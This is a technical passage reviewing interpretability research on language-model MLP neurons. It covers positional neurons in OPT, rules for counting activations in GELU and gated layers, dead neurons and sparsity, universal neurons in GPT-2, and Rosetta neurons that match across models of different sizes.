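Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion, neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and those that reach only one become more common. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something more meaningful.

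The count of positional neurons supports only part of this. It shows that fewer individual neurons mark exact ranges in the larger models. But a large model could spread the same information over many neurons that each depend on position too slightly to meet the study's threshold.

In most models, positional neurons also come in two phases, with one rise and fall in roughly the first third of the layers and another, with weaker patterns, in the rest. Voita and colleagues hypothesise that the model first uses position to recognise short local patterns, and later to make use of longer contexts. Their main evidence is that the first phase coincides with the layers that contain dead neurons and n-gram detectors.

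### Training without position encoding, and for longer

OPT models receive a vector for each position along with the tokens. To find out whether positional neurons depend on these vectors, Voita and colleagues trained two new 125m models, one with them and one without. They trained both models for 300,000 batches on a smaller corpus of 3 billion tokens.

The model without position vectors also developed neurons with strong positional patterns. This is possible because each token can draw only on earlier ones, so what it can draw on differs systematically between the start and end of a text. But none of the model's neurons oscillated. Their patterns were coarser, with some neurons indicating whether a position is before or after a certain point.

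They also compared versions of the standard model trained for 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three had strong positional patterns, but only the one trained longest had oscillating neurons. At OPT's batch size of 0.5 million tokens for this model, 300,000 batches is 150 billion tokens, or about 50 passes through the corpus. The model seems to need a long time to learn exact position, even when it receives position as part of the input. The comparisons involve only one model of each kind, so they don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

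The training-length result also complicates the trend with size. Zhang and colleagues used larger batches for most of their larger models, so these models made fewer updates to their weights for the same amount of text. They planned the learning rate over 300 billion tokens. If each model trained for that long, the numbers of updates are:

| Model | Tokens per batch | Updates | Oscillating neurons |
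|---|---|---|---|
| 125m | 0.5 million | 600,000 | Most common type |
| 1.3b and 2.7b | 1 million | 300,000 | Most common type |
| 13b and 30b | 4 million | 75,000 | None |
| 66b | 2 million | 150,000 | None |

The new 125m model had no oscillating neurons after 150,000 updates and had some after 300,000. The same difference in updates separates the original OPT models without oscillating neurons from those with them. The larger models may lack these neurons because of their size, or because they made too few updates to develop them. The second explanation fails if the amount of text matters more than the number of updates, because every model would have seen 300 billion tokens. Separating the effect of size from that of updates would require training a large model with small batches, or a small one with large batches.

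### What positional neurons mean for the key-value account

Token detectors such as the "weather" neuron largely fit the key-value account, in which keys are textual patterns and values are likely next tokens. A strongly positional neuron fits neither part of that account. If it is active at the same positions in an encyclopedia article and in computer code, its input weights are not detecting anything in the wording. Its output weights also have no obvious next tokens to promote, because knowing that a token is at position 700 gives almost no information about which word comes next. Voita and colleagues report that the output weights of these neurons do not seem to encode meaningful distributions over the vocabulary, but they give no figures. A more natural role for such a neuron is to pass on positional information that later layers can use.

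This is a good argument against the claim that every neuron works as a key-value memory for text. It is much weaker evidence about how most neurons work, because the ten oscillating neurons in the second layer of the 125m model are only 0.3% of that layer. Someone could also defend the account by broadening it so that a key may match anything in the residual stream, including position, and a value may be any information passed to a later layer. The broader version is compatible with positional neurons, but it mostly restates how an MLP layer computes its output, and researchers could no longer use it to predict what they will find when they examine a neuron.

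### The 350m exception

The 350m model differs from both the 125m and 1.3b models, although its size would suggest results between theirs. It has nearly three times as many neurons as the 125m model, but none are dead. It has positional neurons, but its neurons are not specialised for a few n-grams as those in the other models are.

Voita and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard average and spread. In the other OPT models, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream before using it, so normalisation doesn't change the stream itself. The 350m model normalises the stream itself after each attention and MLP layer adds its output, so every layer also rescales the outputs of earlier layers. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) independently notes this unusual placement in the published model.

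*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that normalisation plays a critical role in how sparse the activations of image-processing transformers become. This finding does not explain the 350m result by itself, because the MLP layers in the 350m model also receive normalised input. The model normalises after each attention layer, directly before the MLP layer.

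The model differs in a second way, which Voita and colleagues do not mention. According to Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, it represents each token with 512 numbers and then expands them to the 1,024 of its residual stream. The Hugging Face documentation lists the full width of the residual stream as the default and the 350m model as one exception. This difference could plausibly affect early layers in particular, since they read vectors that are still close to the original token representations. One model is not enough to determine which of the two differences removed the dead neurons, or whether both were necessary.

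Either way, a change in architecture affected the number of dead neurons more than a change in size did. Without the 350m model, the results from the other seven would suggest that adding parameters is enough to produce more dead neurons. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about newer models by instead measuring how many activations can be removed before performance suffers. Larger models could generally lose more, but size alone did not determine how many.

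## What counts as active when a neuron is never exactly zero?

To repeat the OPT counts on models with smoother activation functions or gated layers, researchers first have to decide which activations are too small to matter, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

### GELU and SiLU

The two most common replacements for ReLU are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

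where $z$ is the total that a neuron computes from its input weights. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both rise smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas ReLU multiplies $z$ by exactly 0 or exactly 1. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, describes GELU as the average output of a switch that lets $z$ through whenever it exceeds a random, normally distributed threshold. ReLU and SiLU belong to the same family, and for ReLU the threshold is always zero.

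| Total $z$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.0000014 | −0.033 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Apart from rounding, GELU and SiLU are zero only when $z$ is exactly zero. This almost never happens, because $z$ is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. Both functions' negative values are small, with a minimum of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

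### Gated layers and the sign of an activation

A gated MLP layer gives each neuron two sets of input weights instead of one:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, one using its gate weights $g_i$ and the other using its up weights $u_i$. The neuron's activation is found by applying SiLU to the gate sum and multiplying the result by the up sum. This design is called SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU.

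The up total can have either sign, so the activation can too:

| Gate total | Up total | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

If the neuron's output weights are (0, 0, 0.5), it adds 2.64 to the third number of the residual stream in the first case and subtracts 2.64 from it in the second. A gated neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

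In a gated layer, the sign of a single neuron's activation is partly an accident of training, because reversing the signs of both the neuron's up weights and its output weights leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. This is a serious problem for the "above zero" rule. A neuron that is above zero at 30% of positions would be above zero at 70% after the reversal.

A researcher could instead apply the rule to the gate total, whose sign is not arbitrary in this way. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested what the rule would then miss in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer they chose the 1% of neurons whose gate totals deviated most from a bell curve, and set only the negative totals to zero, as ReLU would. All three models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Doing the same to a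 random 1% of neurons did little damage. Negative gate totals therefore matter a great deal in a few unusual neurons, but the "above zero" rule would record those neurons as inactive whenever their totals were negative.

### Four rules for "active"

Suppose a gated neuron has these activations at ten positions:

0.02, −0.04, 4.0, −0.3, 0.01, −1.8, 0.2, −0.02, 0.05, 0.6

None of them is zero, so counting nonzero values would give an activation frequency of 100%. Other rules give very different answers:

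| Rule | Active values | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 4.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 60% |
| Size above 0.1, ignoring sign | 4.0, −1.8, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 | 50% |
| Size above the 80th percentile | 4.0, −1.8 | 20% |
| Largest values that make up 90% of the total size | 4.0, −1.8, 0.6 | 30% |

The last row illustrates a rule based on harm. It assumes tests have shown that the model works almost as well when only these values are kept. Researchers usually apply the percentile and harm rules to a whole layer rather than to one neuron.

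The "above zero" rule counts 0.01 as active and misses −1.8, the second-largest value in the list by absolute value. A cutoff on absolute value avoids both errors. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes TEAL, a method that sets one cutoff for each weight matrix after looking at about 20,000 tokens. TEAL can ignore 40–50% of the values that these matrices receive with little loss of accuracy, because most values lie close to zero. But the size of an activation is partly arbitrary, so a cutoff of 0.1 may mean different things for two neurons. For example, multiplying a neuron's up weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger without changing the model's output.

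A percentile rule adapts to the typical size of activations in a layer, but it fixes the layer's average activation frequency in advance. If the cutoff is the 80th percentile, about 20% of activations are active in every layer of every model. The rule can still show which neurons in a layer are active most often, but not whether larger models are sparser. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that removing the same share of activations does more damage in some layers than in others, and proposes choosing each layer's cutoff by how much the removal changes the layer's output.

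### How much activity does a modern model need?

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* measured how many activations could be removed from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 models with little harm to performance. At each position, the researchers kept a layer's largest activations, enough to make up a fraction $p$ of the total size, and set the rest to zero. They then ran the model on nine tests, including reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and trivia. They repeated this with different values of $p$, each time using the same value in every layer. A model's critical sparsity is the largest share of activations they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its original performance.

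| Family | Critical sparsity of neuron activations, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 50%, 4B: 59%, 12B: 69%, 27B: 74% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 44%, 3B: 50%, 8B: 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 47%, 1.5B: 50%, 3B: 71%, 7B: 61%, 14B: 72%, 32B: 66% |

Larger Gemma and Llama models could lose a greater share of their neurons. Qwen2.5 follows the trend only loosely, which the researchers think may be because its width and depth do not grow evenly with size. A model that can lose a greater share can still need more neurons per layer. At an average position, Gemma 3 1B needs about 3,440 of its 6,912 neurons per layer, while the 27B model needs about 5,570 of its 21,504.

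Critical sparsity also changes after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B but fell from 71% to 60% in Qwen2.5 3B. These changes are as large as many of the differences between model sizes. Critical sparsity varies by task as well. For LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked positions, it was 51% on one common-sense test and 83% on another.

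The researchers describe their figures as a lower bound, because a better way of choosing what to remove might remove more. The harm rule is the best justified of the four, because it is based on what can be removed without harming the model. But it makes "active" a property of the whole layer. An activation of 0.5 may count as active at one position and inactive at another, only because other neurons are more strongly active at the second.

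Rules that serve other purposes can be far stricter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as two separate features, and keeps only about the 50 largest in a layer at each position. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 0.5% of the neurons, compared with the 41% that remain at critical sparsity. Keeping so few makes the model's predictions much worse, but a small trained correction repairs most of the damage. The share of a model's neurons that is active therefore means little unless the rule for counting them is also given.

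### What happened to the "lazy neurons"?

The idea that larger models are sparser comes from ReLU models, where active neurons are easier to count because inactive ones are exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) found that only 3.0% of activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a Google language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. Before training, the figure was about 50%, because random weights produce positive and negative totals equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Deeper and wider versions of T5 had smaller shares of active neurons, but the wider ones had more active neurons in total, as in Gemma 3.

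Li and colleagues also trained an image model on pictures with random labels. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active, even though the model could only memorize which label each picture had received. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself produces sparsity. If so, low activation frequencies are weak evidence that neurons represent specific concepts, and researchers need to look at what activates them.

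Later work confirms that models with activations of exactly zero are usually sparse. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of ReLU. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, gated models with ReLU in place of SiLU reached over 99% zeros under the L1 penalty, with little effect on performance.

The claim that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons has held up less well. It holds in Gemma 3 and Llama, but in Qwen2.5 a larger model can need a greater share than a smaller one. The percentages from the two kinds of study cannot be compared, because T5's 3.0% includes every nonzero activation, however unimportant, while Gemma 3 27B's 26% includes only the activations that remain after a test of whether removing them harms performance.

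### Inactive on one token or dead on all text

A layer can be very sparse at every position without having any dead neurons. Li and colleagues found that every neuron in the first encoder layer of T5-Base was active at least once in 409,600 tokens. The least active neuron was active at about 0.001% of positions, or roughly four tokens. The early layers of the larger OPT models are also sparse, but many of their neurons never activated in 20 million tokens.

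The two quantities are related by

$$\text{share active per token} = \text{share of live neurons} \times \text{average frequency of live neurons}$$

The six-layer ReLU model of Wild and Anderson shows how different the two factors can be:

| Layer | Active at an average token | Active at least once in 512 tokens | Active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
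| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The two layers are about equally sparse at any one token, so reporting only the share of neurons active per token would hide a difference between them. The same small group of neurons is active again and again in the first layer, while different neurons are active for different tokens in the last. Among neurons active at least once in the 8,192 tokens, the average neuron is active on 31% of tokens (4.1/13.3) in the first layer and 3% in the last.

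If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, at least 70% are inactive at every token. But we can infer almost nothing about how many neurons are dead from high sparsity per token.

Wild and Anderson also tested whether neurons that looked dead in a small sample were still useful. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they identified the roughly 30% of neurons that had been inactive throughout one batch of 8,192 tokens, and held them at zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy did not differ measurably from that of a normally trained model. When they disabled the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed. A small sample can therefore be enough to identify neurons that a model hardly needs, although average accuracy would probably not reveal the loss of a neuron that matters only for very rare text.

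In a gated model with SiLU, no neuron is dead in the original sense, because every neuron always adds something to the residual stream. Researchers can instead count a neuron as dead if it never passes a chosen cutoff, but the total then depends on the cutoff.

### When a few activations are extreme

If the 4.0 in the list of ten activations had been 400, the "above zero", fixed-size and percentile rules would all have given the same frequencies as before, so the binary record doesn't show the change. Under the 90% rule, the frequency would have fallen from 30% to 10%, because 400 alone makes up 99% of the new total. The neuron would no longer count as active at some positions where its activation hadn't changed.

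Very large values are common in language models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran about 19.5 million tokens through 27 models and recorded the largest value in each. These peaks ranged from about 100 to 696,320, which occurred in Gemma 3 27B. The median magnitude in the vector containing that peak was 31, about 22,000 times smaller. Larger models in a family usually had higher peaks, but peaks differed much more between families. Qwen3 32B, slightly bigger than Gemma 3 27B, reached only 35,328.

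Most of these values are not neuron activations. In 22 of the 24 models in the main analysis, the peak was in the residual stream, and the survey did not record the product of gate and up totals. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces such extremes to gated MLP layers, which can produce most of the growth in a single step. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* also suggests that extreme values are why its rule gave unusually high sparsity in some layers of Gemma 3 27B.

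Size can matter for less extreme activations as well. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values harmed trained models with 9 and 30 million parameters. These models are tiny, but the result suggests that they depend on how strongly a gate is open, not just whether it is open.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the peaks depend on the choice of text by repeating the measurement on random subsets of their 5,000 text samples, using four models. The standard deviation between repeats was at most 10.1% of the average peak with 1,000 samples and at most 8.2% with 2,000. This variation is small compared with the differences between families, but it probably understates the uncertainty, because all the subsets came from the same collection and none of the texts was longer than 4,096 tokens. Adding more text can also raise a maximum but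 never lower it.

Activation frequencies do not have this problem, but they also vary between batches. In Nemotron-H-8B, 7.3% of activations are nonzero on average. In the least sparse of 256 batches, that share was 0.97 percentage points higher, which means about 13% more nonzero activations than average.

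## What do correlations between models and a neuron's own weights add?

Every rule for calling a neuron "active" discards some information about the size of its activations. Researchers can avoid choosing a rule by correlating the full activations of two neurons. When the neurons belong to separately trained models, a high correlation also shows that both models developed a similar neuron, which counts from one model cannot show. Researchers can also compare the direction a neuron reads from the residual stream with the direction it writes, without running any text through the model.

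### Matching neurons by correlation

The Pearson correlation between two neurons measures how closely their activations rise and fall together over the same text. It is 1 if they always do so in proportion, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Here are three invented neurons at five token positions:

| Neuron | Activations | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|
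| A | 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 4 | 0.25 |

A, B and C are active at the same positions, so they have the same binary activation pattern. B's activations are twice as large as A's, but this doesn't affect their correlation, so it doesn't matter that the scale of a neuron's activations is partly arbitrary. C is strongest where A is weak, so its correlation with A is low.

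### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* to look for neurons that recur across training runs that differ only in random seed. They took five runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For every neuron in one run, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value from each of those four runs.

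A high value is not enough to show that the same neuron has formed twice. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by chance. Two models that both represent whether a text is in French will also have many correlated directions in their layers, whether or not either has a neuron for French. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The rotated coordinates carry much the same information, but each is a mixture of many neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

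$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}$ is its correlation with rotated coordinate $j$. For example, if a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best rotated matches average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this exceeds 0.5, although they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. They ran the same test on Pythia-160M, one of a family of open models made for research:

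| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |

At least 95% of the neurons therefore have no close counterpart, even in a model with the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues take this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. They also suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Their results aren't enough to answer it, because the share of universal neurons differs more than threefold between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of neurons.

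Universal neurons, which recur across models, are active less often than other neurons in their layer and have larger weights. Their values before the nonlinearity are usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. A low activation frequency is therefore a hint that a neuron is universal, although many rarely active neurons may not be.

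### What universal neurons respond to

To sort the universal neurons, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token as having some property or not. They then measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activations the label explains. A score of 0.9 means that the neuron's variance falls by 90% once we know whether the token has the property. They found several families:

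- Unigram neurons, which are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word, are the most common. Most are in the first two layers, and they closely resemble the token detectors in OPT.
- Alphabet neurons respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. There are universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
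- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the model.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or kinds of text, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada.

Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons are for the start-of-text marker alone. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so the researchers suspect that they respond differently to rarer inputs, or that the model combines several imperfect detectors to get a more reliable result.

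Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the OPT study's mutual-information test for positional neurons on GPT-2. They found similar results, with a variety of positional patterns concentrated in the first three layers. Since GPT-2 uses GELU, positional neurons don't depend on ReLU. But the largest GPT-2 model they studied has only about 410 million parameters, so this doesn't test whether oscillating neurons disappear from large models in other families, as they do in OPT.

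### When they form, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They used only 5 million tokens of text and compared each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The share of universal neurons depended far more on the threshold than on the stage of training:

| Share of training completed | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
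|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Half | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Three quarters | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the models had 83% as many universal neurons a quarter of the way through training as at three quarters. Most of them must therefore form early, before the first measurement, so the study can't show exactly when. Over 80% of universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers.

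Nandan and colleagues then set neurons to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. They report that removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing "all" the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe as stated, because it would mean that a model works almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons. Wild and Anderson found that a small model's performance collapsed when they disabled a random 30% of its neurons. Nandan and colleagues also call the non-universal neurons "controls", so they may have removed only a sample of them.

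If the control group was about as large as the universal group, the experiment would show that universal neurons matter more than average. But this could be because their weights are larger, so removing them takes more out of the residual stream. Comparing them with non-universal neurons that have equally large weights would test whether weight size explains the difference.

### Rosetta neurons in models of up to 30 billion parameters

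The GPT-2 studies compared small models that were as alike as possible. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, paired models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with different training data and architectures. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the researchers ran about 10 million tokens through each pair.

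Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the researchers first align the tokens by keeping only the boundaries that both tokenizers share. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and the other into "un" and "happiness", the shared units are "un" and "happiness". The researchers average the first model's activations on "h" and "appiness" to get one value for "happiness".

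They then compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model, and Dravid and colleagues call such neurons Rosetta neurons. If neuron A correlates most strongly with B, but B correlates more strongly with C, then A and B don't match. Unlike the GPT-2 studies, this one sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match even if they are only weakly correlated.

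The number of Rosetta neurons rises with the size of the models, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It closely follows a power law:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and the exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which families are compared. The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. At an exponent of 0.6, 50 times as many neurons gives 50<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 10.5, times as many Rosetta neurons. Their share of all neurons therefore falls to 10.5/50, about a fifth of what it was:

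| Exponent | Rosetta neurons multiply by | Share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 31% |

Two controls suggest that the matching procedure does not produce this growth by itself. Untrained networks with random weights had few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size. When the researchers shuffled the text positions of one trained model, so that the correlations compared activations on unrelated text, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained at any size. When they required only that each neuron be among the other's top few matches, they found more pairs but similar exponents.

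The evidence for an exact power law is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The fits explain about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the counts, but the longest of the five curves covers only six sizes, and two cover only three. Many smoothly rising curves would fit three points that well.

Dead neurons, which never activate and so cannot match anything, could also contribute to the falling share because larger OPT models have more of them, but the effect is too small to explain the trend. Even if 70% of the neurons in the first half of a large OPT model were dead, they would be only 35% of all its neurons, and excluding them would raise the share of Rosetta neurons by about half. The curve for Pythia and GPT-2, which both use GELU, also has an exponent in the same range.

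The paper defines neurons only for ungated layers, but Qwen2.5 has gated layers, where the sign of an activation is partly arbitrary. If the paper used the product of the gate and up totals as the activation, two neurons with the same function but opposite signs would have a correlation near −1 and would not match. This would lower the match counts for model pairs that include Qwen2.5, though not necessarily the rate at which those counts grow.

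The GPT-2 results neither confirm nor contradict the law. The number of universal neurons falls from about 1,530 in GPT-2 small to 1,253 in GPT-2 medium, whereas an exponent of 0.6 would predict an 80% increase. The number almost triples from Pythia-160M to GPT-2 medium.

### Why might the share shrink?

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variation in its best neuron that comes from the feature divided by the variation that comes from everything else.

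The network divides a fixed budget of isolation between the features so as to maximise their total value:

$$\max \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so raising a score from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The budget is proportional to the number of neurons $N$, and $\kappa$ is a constant.

In the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, or the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. This condition gives

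$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The budget determines $r_0$, which grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 2, a network with four times as many neurons can therefore isolate about twice as many features:

| Feature's rank | Isolation score | Score with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
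| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

When two models isolate a feature equally well, with a score of $s$, their neurons for that feature have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, or 0.75 for a score of 3. If 0.75 is the minimum for a reliable match, the number of Rosetta neurons doubles from 50 to 100 in the larger network, but their share halves because that network has four times as many neurons. The larger network uses most of its extra capacity to isolate already isolated features more cleanly.

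The model shows how the trend could arise, but the exponent is a weak test of it. The predicted exponent is $1/\beta$, and the researchers did not measure $\beta$ independently, so the model could fit any exponent below 1. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but they built the simulated neurons with the isolation scores from the theory. The simulations therefore confirm that the matching procedure would detect such a pattern, but they don't show whether real networks divide their capacity this way.

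### Do Rosetta neurons become more selective?

The model also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become cleaner as networks grow, while other neurons remain mixed. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to each neuron and calculated the excess kurtosis of the resulting values, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have values far from the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average rose with network size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons.

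This measure describes a neuron's output, not what activates it. A neuron might score highly even if it promotes the same few related tokens in several unrelated situations, and one that responds to exactly one thing might score near zero because it passes the information to later layers without promoting any token. The results are therefore good evidence that the outputs of Rosetta neurons become more focused on particular tokens, but only indirect evidence that the neurons become less polysemantic.

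The rise may also be partly a selection effect. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger models' neurons. If matching tends to pick out the cleanest neurons, as the theory assumes, then the top 2% will be cleaner on average than the top 10%, even if neurons overall are no cleaner in larger models. Comparing the same share of best-matched neurons at every model size would show how much of the rise remains.

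The researchers also collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia and checked what kind of document each passage came from. In larger models, code and mathematics made up more of these passages, relative to their share of the text, and ordinary prose and conversation made up less. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of data, and randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar. Model size therefore seems to affect which subjects have shared neurons, at least as judged by the neurons' strongest activations.

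The same trends appeared in most of the image models the researchers tested. For these models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. The exception was DINOv3, whose number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Its training adds constraints on its intermediate representations, and the researchers think these may change how features are arranged among neurons. If they are right, the trend depends on the training method as well as on size.

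### Filtering code with one neuron

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a single Rosetta neuron could find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. About 6% of the collection was JavaScript. They chose a neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest activations on other text were on JavaScript, and ranked all the functions by its average activation. They then took the highest-ranked functions until they had 16 million tokens, as many as all the JavaScript in the collection. Finally, they trained GPT-2's largest version, which had seen little code, on this selection and tested it on new JavaScript:

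| Selection | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of the JavaScript that the selection includes. The two shares are almost equal here, so a score of 0.98 means about 98% of the selection is JavaScript. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and lower is better.

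This clearly shows that one neuron can track a programming language almost perfectly on text that played no part in choosing it. It is much weaker evidence about Rosetta neurons in general, because it compares one Rosetta neuron with one non-Rosetta neuron. The researchers also took both neurons from the same layer, and a better non-Rosetta neuron may exist elsewhere in the model. The one they used often selected PHP, another web programming language, which may be why its selection helped GPT-2 more than random functions did, even though only about 9% of it was JavaScript.

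### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

Researchers can analyze a neuron's weights without text. In an ungated layer, they can compute the cosine similarity between the neuron's input and output weights. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights (0.5, 0, 0) detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it. With output weights (−0.5, 0, 0), it subtracts some of that direction. Gerstner and Schütze call the first an enrichment neuron and the second a depletion neuron.

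They studied 12 models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, whose gated layers give each neuron gate weights as well as up weights. They classified a neuron mainly by the similarity between its up weights and its output weights. This avoids the problem of arbitrary signs, since reversing both sets of weights leaves their similarity unchanged. They counted a neuron as enriching if the similarity was above 0.5 and as depleting if it was below −0.5. These thresholds are demanding, since random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

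A neuron is "conditional" if its gate weights point in a different direction from its output weights. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might read and write the direction for "review", but only when its gate detects that the next word should be a verb.

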